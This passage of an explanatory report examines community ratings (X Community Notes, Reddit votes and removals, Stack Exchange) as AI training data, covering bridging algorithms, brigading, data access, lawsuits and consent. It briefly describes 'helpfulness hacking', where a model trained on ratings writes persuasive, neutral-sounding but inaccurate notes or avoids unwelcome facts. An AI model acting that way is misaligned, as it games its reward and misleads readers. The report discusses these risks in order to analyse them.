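Most notes never reach helpful status. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 10.85% of the 2.3 million notes in their data were published, after leaving out those with very few ratings. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024). The rate varies by subject, from 27% for scams to about 7% for immigration and elections. Training a model only on published notes would give it more examples of how to warn about a fake giveaway than of how to discuss immigration with people who disagree about it.

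Besides disagreement, a lack of ratings can keep notes from being published. More than half of the notes that still need ratings have fewer than 10. Only 7.8% of Greek notes were published, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that 11.7% would be if Greek notes received as many ratings as notes in general.

A developer can also train on unpublished notes, because the algorithm calculates intercepts for many of them. But the penalties pull the intercepts of notes with few ratings towards zero. A low intercept may therefore mean that few people rated the note, so the developer would need to give notes with few ratings less weight.

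Delay is a bigger problem for readers than for model training. Notes typically take about six hours to get a verdict, during which a false post can spread widely, and AI notes were hardly faster than human ones, according to the R Street Institute. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) recounts that X began testing a new way of combining scores in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. For a developer who trains a model months later, a verdict that took a day is as useful as one that took an hour.

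### More than one kind of disagreement

The algorithm represents each viewpoint by a single number, called a factor, but people who agree about politics may disagree about whether to trust health agencies or the mainstream press. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave every rater and note a second factor, the model's typical error on ratings it hadn't seen fell by 6%. Adding a third reduced the error by only 0.3%. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine had the most extreme positions on it.

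Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left–right disagreement, X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those with the most. The notes with the most disagreement also had low intercepts in the two-factor model, so adding the second factor wouldn't get them published under the current rule. The gap in publication rates therefore isn't enough to conclude that the algorithm wrongly rejects notes that unite left and right.

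X would also have to decide what counts as bridging. Requiring agreement on both factors would mean publishing even fewer notes, while accepting agreement on either would let through notes that divide people who trust institutions from those who don't. Anyone training a model with RLCF would face the same choice.

### Strategic ratings

Bridging makes it harder for a large camp to push a note through, but it can make it easier for a small camp to block one. In the example above, if the ten raters in the smaller camp switch from rating note Y at 0.8 to rejecting it, its average falls only from 0.80 to 0.72, but its intercept falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The algorithm can't distinguish raters who sincerely changed their minds from raters who were following instructions.

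Some campaigns have tried to sway these votes. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another one.

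One possible defence is to give more weight to reliable raters. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) say that the current model gives everyone equal influence once it has accounted for their viewpoint, and they propose adding a measure of each rater's quality. As with the reputation systems used against brigading, the difficulty is to avoid treating honest dissenters as bad raters.

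### Agreement is not truth

Suppose note X in the example cites an official count to show that a politician's claim is false, and the politician's supporters reject the note. Note Y says only that the claim is disputed, which both camps find reasonable. The algorithm scores Y higher, although X is more informative and may be completely accurate. A language model trained to maximise the intercept could learn to avoid any fact that one side dislikes.

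Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They expect that maximising only the predicted score would produce bland, inoffensive notes, so they suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", where a model writes persuasive notes that sound neutral but aren't accurate. Rewarding variety might make notes less bland, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. To help raters notice errors, Li and colleagues propose having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it.

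It therefore makes sense to check facts first, as with a minimum safety standard, and use bridging only to rank the accurate responses. If the question is whether a vaccine causes a disease, the evidence should determine the answer, and bridging could help choose the wording that sceptical readers are most likely to accept. If the question is whether taxes should be higher, there may be no correct answer to check, and bridging is a better default than whatever the largest camp prefers.

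## Who may use these records, and will communities keep producing them?

Bridging requires a record of how each person voted on many items, and on Reddit only the company has that record. The table shows who can normally see each kind of Reddit record.

| Record on Reddit | Public | The subreddit's moderators | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment's score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who voted, and how | No | No | Yes |
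| The text of a comment that a moderator removed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who removed it | Only if the team publishes its log | Yes | Yes |
| A report and its stated reason | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who sent the report | No | No | Yes |

Reports reach moderators through the modqueue, the list of items awaiting review that Bajpai and Chandrasekharan studied. Moderators can also see which reported comments a colleague approved. A moderation team could therefore build clean pairs of removed and kept replies, but only for its own subreddit. Such pairs can't be built from Reddit's public data.

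Some other sites are more open. Wikipedia publishes its reverts, and Stack Exchange's public data dump lists individual votes with their type and date, but not the voter's name.

### What researchers lost in 2023

Until 2023, many researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, an independent archive that copied posts and comments from the site. For January 2023 alone it held 36 million posts and 254 million comments from 336,949 subreddits, according to *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025). The archive was never complete, because it could miss text that moderators removed before Pushshift copied it and votes that people cast afterwards. A dataset built from it may therefore contain early scores instead of final ones.

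In April 2023 Reddit announced limits on free use of its API, the interface through which other programs read the site, and soon afterwards cut off Pushshift. Search Engine Journal reported that non-commercial researchers could keep using the API if they agreed not to release sensitive data or "products built using Reddit content". A reward model trained on Reddit votes might well count as such a product. Reddit's chief technology officer, Christopher Slowe, wrote that the company did not want to inhibit academic research or make money from it.

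Researchers soon ran into difficulties anyway. Media Cloud, a tool for searching news and social media, had switched off its Reddit search by November, according to its *Update to Tooling* (2023). Sarah Gilbert and Brandi Geurkink, who both work with independent researchers, wrote in early 2024 in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Reddit's decision to cut off researchers is bad for its business* that Reddit had invited researchers to apply for more access, but many had heard nothing six months later. Gilbert's lab at Cornell got an answer only through a personal contact. Moderators could apply to use the old archives, but researchers who needed them were relying on torrents, unofficial copies with no assurance of quality or legality.

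Access has since improved for a few people. Reddit and the non-profit OpenMined have built a programme for researchers, and OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* reports dozens of participants and plans for an outside board to review requests. For everyone else, NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit* places the site's data transparency in its "Negligible" band. In NetLab's tests, the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on how the results were sorted, and there was no way to search by date range. This would be a serious obstacle to drawing a random sample of comments from one month.

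Removed text is the hardest to get. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about the effects of moderation, leaves out removed posts because its makers couldn't access them. *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) presents software that saves posts as they appear and later checks what happened to them, much the same method used to build the 2016–17 removal corpus. The software can't recover anything moderators removed before a researcher started running it.

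It also relies on Reddit's API. Reddit plans to start removing access for unregistered programs on 12 January 2027 and to end public access in March 2027, according to announcements quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026). Programs would then have to run on Reddit's own developer platform. About 14,000 programs had registered by early October, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026).

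### Terms, licences and lawsuits

Reddit's users own what they write and license it to the company. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) relied on the API terms in force before the 2023 changes. Stanford quotes those terms as granting a revocable licence to "copy and display" users' content, and says its team had no agreement with Reddit. The quoted words don't mention training a model, so it is debatable what a developer may do with the dataset.

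US copyright law protects expression, not facts, so a comment's vote score is probably free to use. But a preference pair also includes the text of both comments, which copyright may protect, and a site's terms can restrict how people collect the scores or the text.

Stack Exchange posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same licence. It is unclear how a reward model trained on millions of answers should credit their authors, or whether the model counts as an adaptation. Since 2024 the company has also asked people who download its data dump to agree not to use it to train large language models, so the authors' licence may permit a use that the download terms do not.

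Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI licenses to its content, and has sued companies that it accuses of taking the content without paying.

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of copying Reddit's content with bots and training the chatbot Claude on it. Reddit brought five claims under California law, including breach of contract and interference with its contracts with users, but did not claim copyright infringement. Anthropic argued that this was really a copyright dispute and moved it to federal court, but in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, stresses that the order decides where the case is heard, not who wins. The order still matters to developers because fair use, the argument that has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright claims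 but not to breach of contract.

The second suit, filed in New York in October 2025, is against Perplexity, whose AI answers questions by searching the web, and SerpApi, which sells a tool for copying Google's search results. Reddit (2025) alleges that Perplexity's citations of Reddit rose fortyfold after Reddit told it to stop. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of Reddit's claims go ahead under a US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. The lock in this case is Google's system meant to keep bots away from its search results. The ruling means only that Reddit's allegations, if true, could support a case.

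The New York court dismissed the claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because it saw them as essentially copyright claims, while the California court found that Reddit's similar claims against Anthropic went beyond copyright. The New York case is about text that Perplexity looks up when it answers a question, so even a final judgment might do little to settle whether companies may train AI models on votes.

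Critics object that Reddit is defending something it doesn't own. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, points out that users hold the copyright in their posts. SerpApi's chief executive, quoted by The Salem News, makes the same argument and adds that Reddit is selling the posts without users' knowledge or consent. On the legal question, the court answered that Reddit wrote tens of thousands of posts itself, and that the law lets anyone who has suffered the right kind of injury sue, not only copyright owners. That answer doesn't settle whether users ever meaningfully agreed to the sale.

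### Did anyone agree to this?

People who voted on a recipe in 2015 were helping other cooks find it, and had little reason to expect that their votes might train a chatbot. A survey of 368 Twitter users, cited in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that few knew researchers could use their public tweets and most thought researchers should ask first. Their answers depended heavily on who was doing the research and why. Someone who would help a university study harassment might refuse to help a company build a product, but a company can easily end up using a dataset that was released for such a study.

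A vote total reveals little about any single voter, so the main objection to using vote totals concerns the purpose. Using removed text also raises a privacy problem. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert acknowledged that using it is controversial and discussed it with their university's ethics board before starting. They decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, because removed comments show how communities govern themselves and could lead to better tools for moderators. They left out names and subreddits. They also excluded comments that people had deleted themselves, since everyone they consulted felt those were different from removed comments.

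That distinction makes sense, because someone who deletes their own comment has clearly withdrawn it, whereas someone whose comment was removed by a moderator may have wanted it to stay up. But that person didn't agree to its release in a dataset of violations either. Leaving out the name is also weak protection for an unusual comment, since an archive that copied it before the removal may still show who wrote it. The corpus was meant for moderation tools, so a developer who uses it to train a general chatbot can't just assume that the ethics board's reasoning applies.

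Pushshift kept posts that users had deleted. According to *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, people who wanted their posts gone had to take an extra step to opt out, and Pushshift was slow to act on requests. The New York court found that being able to delete posts helps people speak openly about subjects such as addiction and fertility, and that copying that bypasses deletion could damage Reddit's reputation. The same reasoning counts against some of the archives that researchers miss most. Reddit's restrictions protect both users' privacy and its own licence income, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

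### What the work is worth

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Hanlin Li, Brent Hecht and Stevie Chancellor, 2022) uses moderation logs to estimate that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020, worth about $3.4 million a year at $20 an hour. Gilbert and Geurkink note that other large platforms spend hundreds of millions on comparable services. Neither figure measures what moderators' decisions are worth as training data, which depends on what a developer would pay for them.

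Reuters reported in 2024 that Google was paying Reddit about $60 million a year under a licence deal. Reddit's members now write more than 4 billion posts and comments a year. If the company divided all of that money equally among the new posts and comments, the writer of each would get about 1.4 cents, while people who wrote older posts, voters and moderators would get nothing.

Unequal shares could be larger but harder to justify. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (2019), Nicholas Vincent and colleagues simulated several ways of paying people for data. They found that seemingly minor design choices could concentrate the money among very few people or favour some demographic groups. Paying for votes would also give people a reason to cast more of them, even on posts they hadn't read. When Reddit sold shares to the public in 2024, it let some moderators and active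 members buy at the offering price, which was set before trading began. This gave them a chance to profit but did not pay them for past work.

Communities might prefer something other than money in return, such as access to the models, better moderation tools or a say in who gets the data. Gilbert and Geurkink argue for giving communities a say over their data and want Reddit to make clear how users consent to sharing. Paying each subreddit would be simpler than paying individuals, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the subreddit, and moderators are unrepresentative.

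### Are people still contributing?

Stack Overflow has had the clearest decline. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. New posts got about the same votes as before, so the decline wasn't limited to poor posts. The site had already been shrinking for years, and by 2025 the number of new questions was well under a tenth of its peak.

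Counts of Reddit posts and comments, by contrast, show no sign of a collapse. At the monthly rate Pushshift recorded in January 2023, users would have written about 1.7 billion in half a year. Reddit counted 2.2 billion in the second half of 2025, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable. People can ask a chatbot to fix their code, but it can't replace the company of other fans of a television series.

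Protests have had less effect than their size might suggest. In June 2023 nearly 9,000 of more than 100,000 active subreddits closed temporarily over the new API prices, according to Fortune (2023), and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, refused to negotiate. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) followed users of the independent apps that shut down that July. Of these users, 22% left, but the group's comments fell by only 16%, so those who left were probably less active than average. These figures cover only this group and don't measure lost votes or moderation, which could matter more for preference data.

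Stack Overflow's contributors protested too. Many moderators went on strike in June 2023 after the company restricted their ability to remove posts they suspected were AI-written. In May 2024, when the company announced a deal with OpenAI, some members tried to delete or deface their best answers. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The Creative Commons licence can't be withdrawn, so deleting an answer wouldn't have stopped anyone from using an existing copy.

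### What changes in data collected after 2022

SHP contains only posts from before 2023, so almost all its comments came from people. Anyone building a new version couldn't assume that. In April 2025 the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, one of the subreddits in SHP, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. The comments won over 100 "deltas", which members award to comments that change their minds. In a preference dataset, they would look like unusually persuasive comments written by people.

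Votes for AI-written comments still have value, because they express readers' preferences and because pairs of model-written responses are often more useful for training than pairs written by people. But they would mislead a developer who wants to learn how people write, or who relies on the author having real experience of a divorce or a disease. Votes cast by AI accounts are worse because they don't express any reader's preference. Nobody outside Reddit can measure how common these votes are.

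Removals are also changing. In August 2026 Reddit introduced Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule that moderators have written in plain language. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that more than 700 communities had tested it and that all new communities can now use it. Rules Hub will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, which also acts automatically but follows patterns that a moderator has chosen. A model trained on removals by Rules Hub would partly copy another model's reading of the rules, including its mistakes.

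The group of voters may also change. In the second quarter of 2026, 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors weren't logged in (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*), so they could read comments but not vote on them. If Reddit persuades many of them to create accounts, scores from 2027 may reflect a broader audience than scores from 2022. A developer who combines the two periods could then mistake a change in who votes for a change in what people like.
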